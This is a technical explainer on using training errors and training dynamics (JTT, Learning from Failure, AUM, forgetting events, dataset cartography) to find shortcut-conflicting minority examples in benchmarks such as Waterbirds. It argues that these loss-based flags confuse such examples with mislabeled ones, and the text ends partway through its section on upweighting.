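# Using training errors and training dynamics to find minority-group examples

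## Shortcuts, minority groups and four kinds of difficult example

In machine learning, a shortcut, or spurious attribute, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. For example, if most photographs of ducks show water, a classifier can use water to recognize ducks, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer for a duck on a lawn. Such examples are usually rare, and a classifier that relies on the shortcut does badly on them.

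Several methods for repairing such classifiers start by looking for these rare examples in the training data. Ideally a person has already marked them, but often nobody has, and the methods then guess from the training run. They treat an example as a probable exception to the shortcut if the model gets it wrong early or its error stays high, and they give it extra weight in a second round of training. However, wrong labels and unclear photographs can produce the same error patterns.

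### Waterbirds

The standard test case is a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs in the CUB-200-2011 dataset and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each image is labelled waterbird or landbird. Seabirds (such as gulls, terns and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) count as waterbirds, and every other species is a landbird. The background is either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the background predicts the label even though it doesn't affect what kind of bird it is.

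A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, for which Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give the training counts:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Label that the background suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | right |
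| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | right |

An example is shortcut-consistent if the shortcut predicts its correct label and shortcut-conflicting if it does not. Many papers call these "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting". A minority group is a group that is rare in the training data. In Waterbirds, the 240 shortcut-conflicting images also make up the two minority groups.

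### How a high average hides a failure

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here ℓ measures how badly the model does on image x with label y. Every image has equal weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the total weight. A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) right, but it would get every image in the two minority groups wrong.

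Worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst, can reveal failures that average accuracy hides. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds until it fit every training image, its average test accuracy was 97.3% but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Their average weights each group by its share of the training data, so a group as small as the waterbirds on land can lose 40 points of accuracy and lower the average by less than half a point. To measure accuracy on the small groups, they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, which gave them 642 waterbirds on land.

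Average accuracy doesn't determine how badly a model does on the worst group. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, also report an ERM model with 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds, but theirs gets 72.6% on the worst group. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, got ERM up to 85.5% on the worst group after trying 50 combinations of training settings and keeping the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Tuning probably accounts for much of this spread, so anyone who claims to beat ERM on Waterbirds should specify which ERM baseline they used.

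Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, uses a group label on every training example to minimize the average loss of the worst-off group instead of the average over all examples. Such labels are often missing, because someone has to suspect the shortcut in advance and then mark every example for it, which in a collection of online comments means checking each comment for every demographic identity it might mention. In symbols, with n_g examples in group g, the objective is:

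$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Group labels help a lot when they are available. Sagawa and colleagues trained both methods on Waterbirds for one pass through the training data (one epoch), and group DRO reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group while ERM reached 6.7%. Methods that guess group membership try to recover some of that gain without the labels. However, Idrissi and colleagues point out that all the methods they compared, including those that train without group labels, still need group labels on a validation set to choose their settings.

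### The other benchmarks

Four more datasets recur in this literature.

- CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is blond or not blond, the spurious attribute is gender, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- MultiNLI contains 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The label says whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither; the spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence. The smallest group is 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation.
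- CivilComments contains online comments with the label toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity. In the common four-group version the smallest group is 12,731 toxic comments that mention no identity. Liu and colleagues use a finer version with 16 overlapping groups.
- Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits, tinted so that color predicts the digit's class. The smallest group consists of digits in an unexpected color, and its size varies because researchers choose the proportion themselves.

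Results on Waterbirds may not carry over to other datasets, because its backgrounds predict the type of bird unusually well. Hill and colleagues report that 98.4% of the training images with a land background show landbirds, and 85.2% of those with a water background show waterbirds. In CelebA, 24.2% of the women are blond and 2.0% of the men. Gender affects the odds of being blond, but the best guess from gender alone is still "not blond" for everyone. That guess would be wrong about all 24,267 blond people in the training set, 94% of whom are women. So even a model that relied entirely on gender would make most of its errors on people outside the smallest group, blond men.

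The papers also disagree on which CelebA groups are minorities. Liu and colleagues count blond men and non-blond women, although non-blond women are the largest group in the training set, with 71,629 images. Hill and colleagues take the smaller group within each class, which gives blond men and non-blond men.

The smallest group can also be easier than a larger one. On MultiNLI, Liu and colleagues' ERM model had its lowest accuracy, 67.9%, on pairs that contain a negation and have the "neither" label. Its accuracy on the smallest group was 80.4%.

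### From failure to minority membership

These methods assume that a model learns the shortcut before it learns the features that define the class. Such a model makes errors on the examples where the shortcut fails, so its errors identify the minority group.

Results on Waterbirds give some support to the assumption. After one epoch, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model classified 86.2% of the training images correctly on average, but only 7.1% in the worst group. The same kind of network, trained to the end, reached 100% in every group. The errors therefore appear in the training data only for part of training, and any flag (a per-example signal from the training run that stands in for minority membership) has to be measured before they disappear.

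Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a toy example. They trained a linear classifier on artificial data with one core feature that always agrees with the class, one spurious feature that has a correlation of 0.8 with the class, and 1,200 noise features. They made the scale of the spurious feature four times that of the core feature, which makes it faster to learn. The ERM model used the spurious feature to separate the majority examples and then memorized the minority examples by their noise. It did poorly on minority examples that were not in the training set.

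That shows how the assumption can hold, but not that it does hold for real photographs, because Idrissi and colleagues set the difference in learning speed themselves. If a shortcut were slower to learn than the class itself, such as a faint watermark in one corner, the model's early errors would have little to do with the shortcut.

If the assumption holds, models tend to fail on minority examples. But the methods rely on the converse, that the examples models fail on tend to belong to the minority, and this does not follow. Mislabeled examples are the most obvious problem. As *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out, they also incur large losses, so a method that selects by loss collects them along with minority examples.

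### Four kinds of example that look alike

A training example can give a model trouble for at least four reasons, and each calls for different treatment.

A difficult example may be correctly labeled but conflict with the shortcut. A gull on a bamboo-forest background, labeled "waterbird", is a good training example. A trainer should upweight it, because images like this one separate the bird from its usual surroundings, and the Waterbirds dataset has very few of them.

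A difficult example may be mislabeled. The Western Meadowlark is a grassland songbird, but *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), which builds a new dataset from the bird photographs used in Waterbirds, lists it under "water". The Eastern Towhee and the Western Wood Pewee, also landbirds, have the same wrong label. All three names contain "tern", the name of a seabird, so a careless text search is a likely cause. Waterbirds also contains wrong labels, which *MaskTune* (2022) attributes to similar species names. A trainer should correct such a label or drop the example. Upweighting the example is the worst option because it multiplies the damage from the wrong label. In the settings that Liu and colleagues chose for Waterbirds, every flagged image counted 100 times.

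These two kinds are easy to confuse. If the meadowlark is on a forest background, it has the recorded label "waterbird" and a land background, like the gull. A model that relies on the background gets both wrong, with equal confidence. The majority is also so large that if just 1.6% of the 3,498 landbirds on land had the wrong label, they would be as numerous as the 56 waterbirds on land.

An example is ambiguous if competent annotators would disagree about its label. Such disagreement is common in fieldwork. *Deep object detection for waterbird monitoring using aerial imagery* (2022) describes a drone survey of nesting islands whose annotators could not reliably tell royal terns from sandwich terns, so both species went into a class called "Mixed Tern". A kingfisher is a fair example of ambiguity between waterbird and landbird. Many kingfishers live along rivers and eat fish, but they are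 neither seabirds nor waterfowl, so the Waterbirds rule makes them landbirds. Two ornithologists who had not read the rule might well disagree. The sensible treatment is to soften the label, for instance to 60% landbird and 40% waterbird, so that training does not push the model to be more certain than the annotators.

Finally, an example may be intrinsically hard because the view is unusual or partly blocked, even though the label is clear. Anyone who knows birds would, after a moment's study, recognize a puffin seen from behind with a rock hiding half its body. A trainer should keep such an example at its ordinary weight. Dropping it would leave the model less prepared for other awkward photographs, and a large extra weight would make the model more likely to memorize it. Whether the example is flagged also depends on the background. The model may classify this puffin correctly against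 the sea, where the shortcut points to the right label, but it gets no such help against a forest.

That last puffin, against the forest, is both intrinsically hard and shortcut-conflicting, and the kinds can overlap in other ways. For example, a gull on a forest background with the label "landbird" is mislabeled, and it is also shortcut-conflicting by its correct label. Because the wrong label agrees with the background, a model that relies on the background will fit the example immediately, and a flag based on errors will miss it. Jo and colleagues treat label noise that falls mainly on minority groups as a separate problem, partly because it damages the groups a robust method most needs. Giving this gull extra weight would do harm until someone corrects its label.

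## How a training run produces the flags

Almost every flag starts from the probability that a model gives to an example's recorded label. That probability usually rises during training, and the methods differ in when they measure it and what they compute from it.

Four invented birds make the differences easier to follow. A mallard on a lake is shortcut-consistent, and a gull in front of a bamboo forest, correctly labeled "waterbird", is shortcut-conflicting. A meadowlark, also in front of a forest, has the wrong label "waterbird". A kingfisher is ambiguous. Suppose that a classifier gives their recorded labels these probabilities at the end of each of six epochs:

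| Bird | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallard (shortcut-consistent) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gull (shortcut-conflicting) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Meadowlark (mislabeled) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Kingfisher (ambiguous) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With two classes, the model classifies a bird as its recorded label whenever it gives that label a probability above 0.50. It classifies the mallard correctly from the start because the lake is enough to predict the label. The gull's probability rises as the model learns to recognize gulls, except for a drop at epoch 5. The meadowlark's probability stays low until the last epoch, when the model memorizes the wrong label, and the kingfisher's fluctuates throughout. Real examples of each kind vary far more, so these numbers illustrate the calculations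 but don't measure how often the flags succeed.

### Errors after a fixed number of epochs

Just Train Twice, or JTT, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses only whether the model is right or wrong at one moment. It has four steps:

1. Train an identification model by ERM for T epochs.
2. Collect the error set E, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set in which each example from E appears λ_up times and every other example appears once.
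4. Train a final model on the new set by ERM.

The final model therefore minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(x_i,y_i;\theta), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where λ_up is the upweighting factor. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary ERM again. Liu and colleagues choose T and λ_up, along with settings such as the learning rate, by the final model's worst-group error on a validation set with group labels.

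T has to be limited because a large network can eventually fit every training example, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did on Waterbirds. An identification model trained for that long would have an empty error set, so the second run would just repeat the first. If training stops too early, the model will also misclassify many shortcut-consistent examples. The best time to stop should be when the model has learned the backgrounds but not yet the birds. The error set should then consist mainly of shortcut-conflicting examples, plus any mislabeled ones that the model has not memorized, though only a check against known groups can establish what it contains.

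For the four birds, the error set depends heavily on T. After one epoch it contains the gull and the meadowlark, and after two it also contains the kingfisher. After four epochs it contains the meadowlark and the kingfisher, and after six only the kingfisher. Every error set that includes the gull also includes the meadowlark, so no choice of T picks out the gull alone.

All flagged examples get the same weight, so even a perfect error set wouldn't balance the groups. If the identification model flagged exactly the 240 shortcut-conflicting images in Waterbirds and each counted 100 times, as in Liu and colleagues' settings, landbirds on water would make up 64% of the second training set. Waterbirds on land, originally the smallest group, would make up 20%.

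JTT selects examples once, whereas a related method, CVaR (conditional value at risk) DRO, revises its selection throughout training. It minimizes the average loss over the fraction α of training examples that currently have the highest loss. No group that makes up a fraction α of the data can have a higher average loss than this, so lowering it also limits the loss of the worst such group. However, the selected examples need not come from the same group. In Waterbirds, setting α to the smallest group's share would select the 56 images with the highest losses, whatever birds and backgrounds they showed. If the four birds were the whole dataset and α were one quarter, CVaR DRO would select the meadowlark first.

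### Two networks trained together

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train the identification model and the final model at the same time. Both networks take a step on every mini-batch, the small random sample of examples used for one update. The first network is meant to rely on the shortcut as much as possible. To encourage this, Nam and colleagues replace its usual loss, cross-entropy, with generalized cross-entropy, or GCE. If p is the probability of the recorded label, the two losses are:

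$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p \qquad\qquad \mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1-p^{q}}{q}$$

The constant q lies between 0 and 1. As it approaches 0, GCE turns into ordinary cross-entropy; Nam and colleagues use 0.7. The difference between the losses is clearest in their gradients, which determine how strongly each example changes the network:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p^{q}\, \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial \theta}$$

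Since p is below 1, the factor p^q shrinks every gradient, but it shrinks those of badly fitted examples the most. At epoch 1 the factor is 0.86 for the mallard, 0.32 for the gull and 0.20 for the meadowlark. The gull still has more influence than the mallard, but its advantage is smaller than under cross-entropy. There, the gradient on the score of an example's own label has size 1 − p, which is 0.20 for the mallard and 0.80 for the gull, a ratio of four. Under GCE the sizes are 0.17 and 0.26, a ratio of about one and a half. Waterbirds on water also outnumber waterbirds on land by almost 19 to 1 in the Waterbirds training set, and with smaller gradients from the exceptions, there is less pressure on the network to learn features other than the background.

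*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) introduced GCE for training sets with wrong labels. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) explains that the aim was to fit the easier, clean data and memorize the noisy examples only slowly. Nam and colleagues use the same property to keep the first network from learning the minority. The loss treats mislabeled and minority examples alike because its only input is p.

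The second network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has a weight that depends on both networks' losses:

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_B}{\mathrm{CE}_B + \mathrm{CE}_D}$$

B stands for the first, biased network and D for the second, debiased one. The weight lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the first network does much worse than the second. Nam and colleagues calculate it from moving averages of the losses because the losses fluctuate between updates. This method doesn't require choosing T or an upweighting factor.

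Suppose the four birds' epoch 1 probabilities came from the first network, and the second network still gives every label a probability of 0.50. Then W is 0.24 for the mallard, 0.46 for the kingfisher, 0.70 for the gull and 0.77 for the meadowlark.

Once the second network improves, though, the order can change. If it raises the gull's probability to 0.90 while the first network stays at 0.20, the gull's weight rises to 0.94. If both networks stay at 0.10 on the meadowlark, its weight is 0.50. So the formula gives more weight to examples that the second network can learn and the first can't, which describes shortcut-conflicting examples well. This protects against wrong labels only until the second network memorizes them. If the second network raised the probability of the meadowlark's wrong label to 0.90 while the first stayed at 0.10, the meadowlark's weight would be 0.96, higher than the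 gull's.

All this depends on the shortcut being easier to learn than the class. Nam and colleagues call a shortcut "malignant" if training on data that contains it lowers accuracy on data where it no longer predicts the label, and "benign" if it doesn't. They interpret malignant shortcuts as the ones that are easier to learn. Users of their method therefore have to judge whether the dataset's shortcut is malignant, but they don't need a group label for every training example.

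### Smooth weights and a deliberately biased first model

With an error set in binary classification, an example gets the full upweighting factor if the model gives its correct class a probability of 0.49, but none at 0.51. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) uses weights that change gradually instead. Its method, AFR, first trains an ERM model in the standard way, without trying to make it more biased. It then weights the examples in a limited reweighting set, giving more weight to those the model predicts poorly, and trains on the weighted set in a second stage. Regularization in this stage reduces overfitting to the limited data.

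A constant γ controls how steep the slope is. At γ = 0 all that remains is a class factor β_y, which is 1 divided by the number of examples of class y in the reweighting set, so that each class has the same total weight. An exponential function has these properties:

$$w = \beta_y\, e^{-\gamma p}$$

With γ = 4 and ignoring the class factor, the last column of the table gives the gull 2.1 times the mallard's weight, the meadowlark 4.8 times and the kingfisher 8.7 times. The first column would give 11, 16 and 2.7 times. A smooth weight thus removes the arbitrary cutoff at 0.50, but it still depends on when the model makes its predictions, at least for examples it trains on. The model couldn't lower its errors on images held out of the first training run by memorizing them, so a reweighting set made of them would have less need for early stopping.

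At any point in training, the example with the lowest probability has the highest exponential weight, whatever the reason its probability is low. The class factor can change the order of examples from different classes, but not the order within a class.

Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, go back to an error set but try to improve the model that produces it. Their method, BAM, gives each training example i a variable b_i of its own, with one entry per class, and adds it to the network's output f_θ(x_i) during the first stage:

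$$\min_{\theta,\, b_1,\ldots,b_n} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i)+\lambda b_i,\; y_i\big)$$

All the b_i start at zero, and training adjusts them together with the network. An example can then reach a low loss either because the network learns to classify it or because its own b_i fits the label. A large λ makes the second route easier, while setting λ to 0 removes it and gives ERM.

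At epoch 1, for example, the network gives the meadowlark's recorded label a probability of 0.10, so that label's score is 2.2 below the other label's. If the meadowlark's own variable adds 3 to that difference, the combined probability becomes 0.69 and the loss drops from 2.30 to 0.37. The force on the network, 1 − p, drops from 0.90 to 0.31. The network is pushed much less to fit the meadowlark, because a variable that affects no other example has already removed most of the loss. An easy example like the mallard hardly needs its variable, since the network fits it quickly anyway.

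At the end of the first stage, BAM removes the variables and collects the examples that the bare network misclassifies. The second stage repeats these examples as JTT does, but continues training the same network instead of starting a new one. If the variables had kept the gull and the meadowlark below 0.50 through epoch 6, the error set at that point would contain both of them and the kingfisher. BAM's error set should be fuller than JTT's and empty more slowly. But the variables hold back any example that the network is slow to fit, including those with wrong labels and awkward views such as a puffin half hidden by a rock. Like GCE, the variables come from research on label noise. Li and colleagues note that Hu and colleagues introduced them there in 2020.

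BAM also has a stopping rule that needs no group labels. For two classes, it stops the second stage at the point where their validation accuracies are closest. Li and colleagues prove that if the accuracies of any two groups differ by at most ε, the accuracies of the classes do too. The converse is not true. On data with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that used only the background would be equally accurate on landbirds and waterbirds, so the rule would not detect its poor accuracy on the minority groups.

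### Forgetting events

The flags so far use a single moment or a running loss. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count reversals over the whole run instead. Let acc_i^t be 1 if the model classifies example i correctly at step t, and 0 otherwise. A forgetting event is a step at which this value drops from 1 to 0, so the count for example i is:

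$$F_i = \sum_{t} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{acc}_i^{t} > \mathrm{acc}_i^{t+1}\big]$$

Checking every example after every update would take too much compute, so Toneva and colleagues record acc_i only when example i appears in a mini-batch and compare it with the value from the example's previous appearance. This can miss a reversal that is undone between appearances, so the recorded number of reversals is a lower bound.

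An example that the model never learns can't be forgotten, so a plain count of forgetting events would give it zero, the same as the easiest example in the dataset. To avoid this, Toneva and colleagues treat never-learned examples as forgotten infinitely often when they sort the dataset. They call an example "unforgettable" only if the model learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again.

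The resulting order starts with examples the model never learns, followed by those it repeatedly learns and forgets. Toneva and colleagues hypothesize that a model repeatedly forgets examples that have little in common with others from the same task. A gull on a forest background could fit that description if the model relies on backgrounds, because most waterbirds appear on water. An atypical photograph or a mislabeled example could also fit it.

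Using one prediction per epoch, the forgetting counts are 0 for the mallard, 1 for the gull, 0 for the meadowlark and 3 for the kingfisher. The gull's one forgetting event comes between epochs 4 and 5. The meadowlark's count is 0 only because of when the counting stopped. After five epochs, the model had never classified it as its recorded label, which would give it an infinite count and put it at the top of the list. In the sixth epoch the model does so for the first time, which moves the meadowlark to the bottom, level with the mallard, and technically makes it unforgettable.

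### Margins averaged over training

A forgetting count doesn't distinguish a narrow error from a confident one, but a margin does. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, calculate it from the model's logits, the raw scores z that it produces before they become probabilities. The margin at epoch t is the logit of the recorded label minus the highest logit of any other label. The area under the margin, or AUM, is its average over the T epochs measured:

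$$M^{(t)}(x,y) = z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{k\neq y} z_k^{(t)}(x) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{AUM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} M^{(t)}(x,y)$$

A negative margin means that the model misclassifies the example. Pleiss and colleagues explain the score in terms of opposing updates. If an image of a bird is mislabeled "dog", its own updates push the model toward "dog", while updates from all the correctly labeled birds push it toward "bird". Until the model memorizes the image, the updates from the other birds tend to be stronger, and the margin stays well below zero. A correctly labeled dog of a rare breed should have a higher margin because updates from other dogs also push the model somewhat toward "dog". The lowest AUM should therefore belong to mislabeled examples.

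When a shortcut exists, updates from similar images can also push the model away from a correct label. If the model judges similarity mostly by background, the images most like the gull in the forest are landbirds on land, the largest group in Waterbirds. Their updates push the model's prediction for the gull toward "landbird", just as updates from other bird images push its prediction for the bird mislabeled "dog" toward "bird".

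With two classes, the margin is log(p / (1 − p)). The gull's six margins are −1.39, −0.85, −0.41, 0.41, −0.20 and 1.39, which average to an AUM of −0.17. The mallard's AUM is 3.08, the kingfisher's is exactly 0 and the meadowlark's is −1.27. Here AUM does separate the gull from the meadowlark if the cutoff falls between their scores.

The typical size of a margin differs between datasets, so the cutoff has to be found for each one. Pleiss and colleagues add a fake class and move randomly chosen training examples into it. For c real classes and N examples, they move N / (c + 1), which makes the fake class about as large as a real one. The model can learn the fake labels only by memorizing them, so these "threshold samples" behave like mislabeled data. Training stops at the first drop in the learning rate, before the model memorizes the difficult examples. They then use the 99th percentile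 of the threshold samples' AUM as the cutoff and mark any remaining example at or below it as mislabeled. A second run with different threshold samples checks the examples that served as threshold samples in the first.

For a two-class problem, N / (c + 1) is a third of the training set. In Waterbirds, each run would move about 1,598 images into the fake class, including, on average, 19 of the 56 waterbirds on land. This would make the smallest group even smaller during the run used to flag examples.

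### Mean and variability of confidence

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use two numbers per example. Confidence is the average probability of the recorded label over E epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p^{(e)}(y_i \mid x_i) \qquad\qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p^{(e)}(y_i \mid x_i)-\hat\mu_i\big)^2}$$

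They also define correctness as the share of epochs in which the model classifies the example correctly. This measure is coarser because it can take only E + 1 values over E epochs.

Plotting every example by its variability and confidence gives a map of the dataset, on which Swayamdipta and colleagues name three regions. Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy-to-learn", those with low values of both are "hard-to-learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous". A mislabeled example should land in the hard-to-learn region if the model keeps assigning its label a low probability, and in the ambiguous region if the model's prediction changes during training. A shortcut-conflicting example could start in the hard-to-learn region and move toward the ambiguous region as training continues.

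"Ambiguous" on this map describes the model. It doesn't mean that annotators would disagree, and the four birds show how far apart the two meanings can be:

| Bird | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallard | 0.93 | 0.07 | 6/6 |
| Gull | 0.46 | 0.20 | 2/6 |
| Meadowlark | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1/6 |
| Kingfisher | 0.50 | 0.07 | 3/6 |

The kingfisher, which ornithologists might argue about, has almost the same variability as the mallard. Its predicted label changes at every epoch because its probability keeps crossing 0.50, but the probability never moves far. The gull has the highest variability because its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.80. A probability that climbs smoothly from low to high has a large standard deviation, so high variability can reflect steady learning as well as fluctuating predictions.

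### How the flags rank the four birds

The remaining scores, calculated from the same six epochs, also disagree. Bold type marks the bird or birds that each flag would select first.

| Flag | Mallard | Gull | Meadowlark | Kingfisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the error set after 1 epoch | no | **yes** | **yes** | no |
| In the error set after 6 epochs | no | no | no | **yes** |
| Learning from Failure weight at epoch 1 (second network at 0.50) | 0.24 | 0.70 | **0.77** | 0.46 |
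| Exponential weight at epoch 6 (mallard = 1) | 1 | 2.1 | 4.8 | **8.7** |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 1 | 0 | **3** |
| Area under the margin (lowest first) | 3.08 | −0.17 | **−1.27** | 0 |
| Mean confidence (lowest first) | 0.93 | 0.46 | **0.25** | 0.50 |
| Variability | 0.07 | **0.20** | 0.17 | 0.07 |

BAM has no row because its variables would change the probabilities themselves. The gull ranks above the other three only on variability, and its lead over the meadowlark is small. A shorter run would shrink the gull's lead. Over the first three epochs, its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and its standard deviation is 0.08, not much above the kingfisher's 0.06.

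Different invented numbers would rank the examples differently. A gull that the model learned at epoch 2 and never misclassified again would have no forgetting events and would drop out of most error sets. The disagreement between flags matters more than the particular order because it means that they measure different kinds of difficulty, not one kind with varying precision. AUM and mean confidence respond to how long the model takes to learn an example, forgetting events to how often it goes from right to wrong, and variability to how much its confidence changes during training.

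### Remove or upweight

Forgetting counts, AUM and the map of confidence and variability were originally developed for purposes other than finding minority groups. Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events to understand how training works, learn how far a dataset could be shrunk, and detect outliers and wrong labels. Pleiss and colleagues used AUM to find mislabeled examples and delete them. Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped confidence and variability to diagnose datasets, and looked for labeling errors in the hard-to-learn region.

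People cleaning a dataset often throw out examples with bad scores. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which a detector gives every example a "trust score" and a filter discards the low-scoring examples before the final training run. Robust training instead gives those examples extra weight.

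Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) made this reversal explicitly in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*. They applied the forgetting count to sentence-pair tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and flagged every example that the model forgot at least once or never learned. They first fine-tuned a large language model on all the training data, then continued on the flagged examples alone at a lower learning rate. On the four birds, their rule would flag the gull, the kingfisher and the meadowlark after five epochs, but only the gull and the kingfisher after six.

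They usually take the flags from a much weaker model than the one they want to improve. One of these weaker models represents each sentence by the average of its word vectors, which ignores word order. It has to rely on cues such as how many words the sentences share, and it has less capacity to memorize the exceptions. A weak identification model thus serves the same purpose as a small T in JTT. But it may also fail on ordinary sentences whose meaning depends on word order, and so flag them whether or not they conflict with a shortcut.

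With an AUM cutoff of −0.1, someone cleaning the data would delete both the gull and the meadowlark, while someone training for robustness would upweight both. Deletion is right only for the meadowlark, which is mislabeled, and upweighting is right only for the gull. Lowering the cutoff to −1 would flag only the meadowlark, which would fix the cleaning but leave the person training for robustness upweighting only the mislabeled bird.

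George and colleagues count an example as mislabeled if the true probability of its recorded label, given the input, is below some threshold. The gull is not mislabeled by this definition, since anyone who can see the bird would call it a waterbird. A trust score is supposed to rank examples in the same order as these true probabilities, but a detector has to estimate that order from a trained model. If the model relies on the background, it will give the gull a low score for the same reason it gives the meadowlark one. George and colleagues acknowledge that rare, useful examples are hard to tell from mislabeled ones where data are sparse, and that their definition may not suit tasks in which underrepresented examples matter most.

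## What theory says a flag can distinguish

The useful fraction of a flagged set depends mainly on the share of examples that conflict with the shortcut and the share that have wrong labels. This fraction is easy to calculate for an idealized identification model that has learned only the shortcut. The formulas and figures for this model follow from its assumptions by simple arithmetic and are not measurements or published results.

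### A model that sees only the background

Suppose there are two classes, a fraction a of the examples conflict with the shortcut, and each label is wrong with probability n, regardless of group. (From here on, n is the noise rate, not the number of examples.) The model predicts "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background, and it flags each example whose recorded label disagrees with its prediction.

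Correctly labeled conflicting examples all end up in the flagged set, and so do mislabeled consistent examples. Mislabeled conflicting examples, such as the gull in the forest with the label "landbird", escape. Purity, the share of flagged examples that are correctly labeled and shortcut-conflicting, is therefore:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{a(1-n)}{a(1-n) + (1-a)n}$$

Purity falls below one half when the second term in the denominator is larger than the first, that is, when (1 − a)n > a(1 − n), which simplifies to n > a. So wrong labels outnumber useful examples in the flagged set exactly when the noise rate exceeds the conflicting share.

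With a = 5%, as in Waterbirds, and n = 10%, purity is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. If only 1% of examples conflict with the shortcut, the same noise rate lowers purity to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8%. With a = 5% and n = 1%, purity is 84%, so even fairly clean labels leave some contamination.

A flagged set can have low purity even when enrichment is high. Enrichment is a group's share of the flagged set divided by its share of the training data. With a = 5% and n = 10%, the model flags 14% of the data. Correctly labeled conflicting examples make up 4.5% of the data and 32% of the flagged set, so they are enriched about sevenfold. Mislabeled consistent examples are enriched by the same factor, and there are about twice as many of them.

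Label errors make flags least useful for the smallest group. If a tenth of the labels in the Waterbirds training set were wrong, about 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land would keep their correct label, but about 350 landbirds on land would be labeled "waterbird". Only 13% of the flagged images with a land background would be correctly labeled minority examples. The figure would be 61% for water backgrounds, which have more minority examples (landbirds) and fewer majority examples (waterbirds) that could be mislabeled.

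### Why no threshold helps

The idealized model's loss on an example depends only on the background and the recorded label. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" therefore has the same loss at every step of training as a true waterbird on land, and so the same margin, forgetting count and average confidence. Any flag calculated from these quantities has to treat the two alike, so a different cutoff, such as flagging only examples with a very high loss, can't remove the wrong labels from the flagged set without also removing the true waterbirds.

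Real forests differ, so a real background classifier would give the two images slightly different losses. But the difference would depend on how typical each forest was, which is unrelated to whether the label is right. A flag can separate the two images only if it uses some information about the core feature, here the bird. That information could come from the same model once it has learned something about birds, from a second model or from a person.

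### What upweighting does to the noise rate

The second training run multiplies the weight of everything in the flagged set, including the wrong labels. With an upweighting factor λ_up, mislabeled examples have this share of the total training weight:

$$n' = \frac{n\,[\,a + \lambda_{\text{up}}(1-a)\,]}{1 + (\lambda_{\text{up}}-1)\,(a + n - 2an)}$$

The expression a + n − 2an is the flagged share of the data. For a = 5%, n = 10% and a factor of 20, the weights change as follows:

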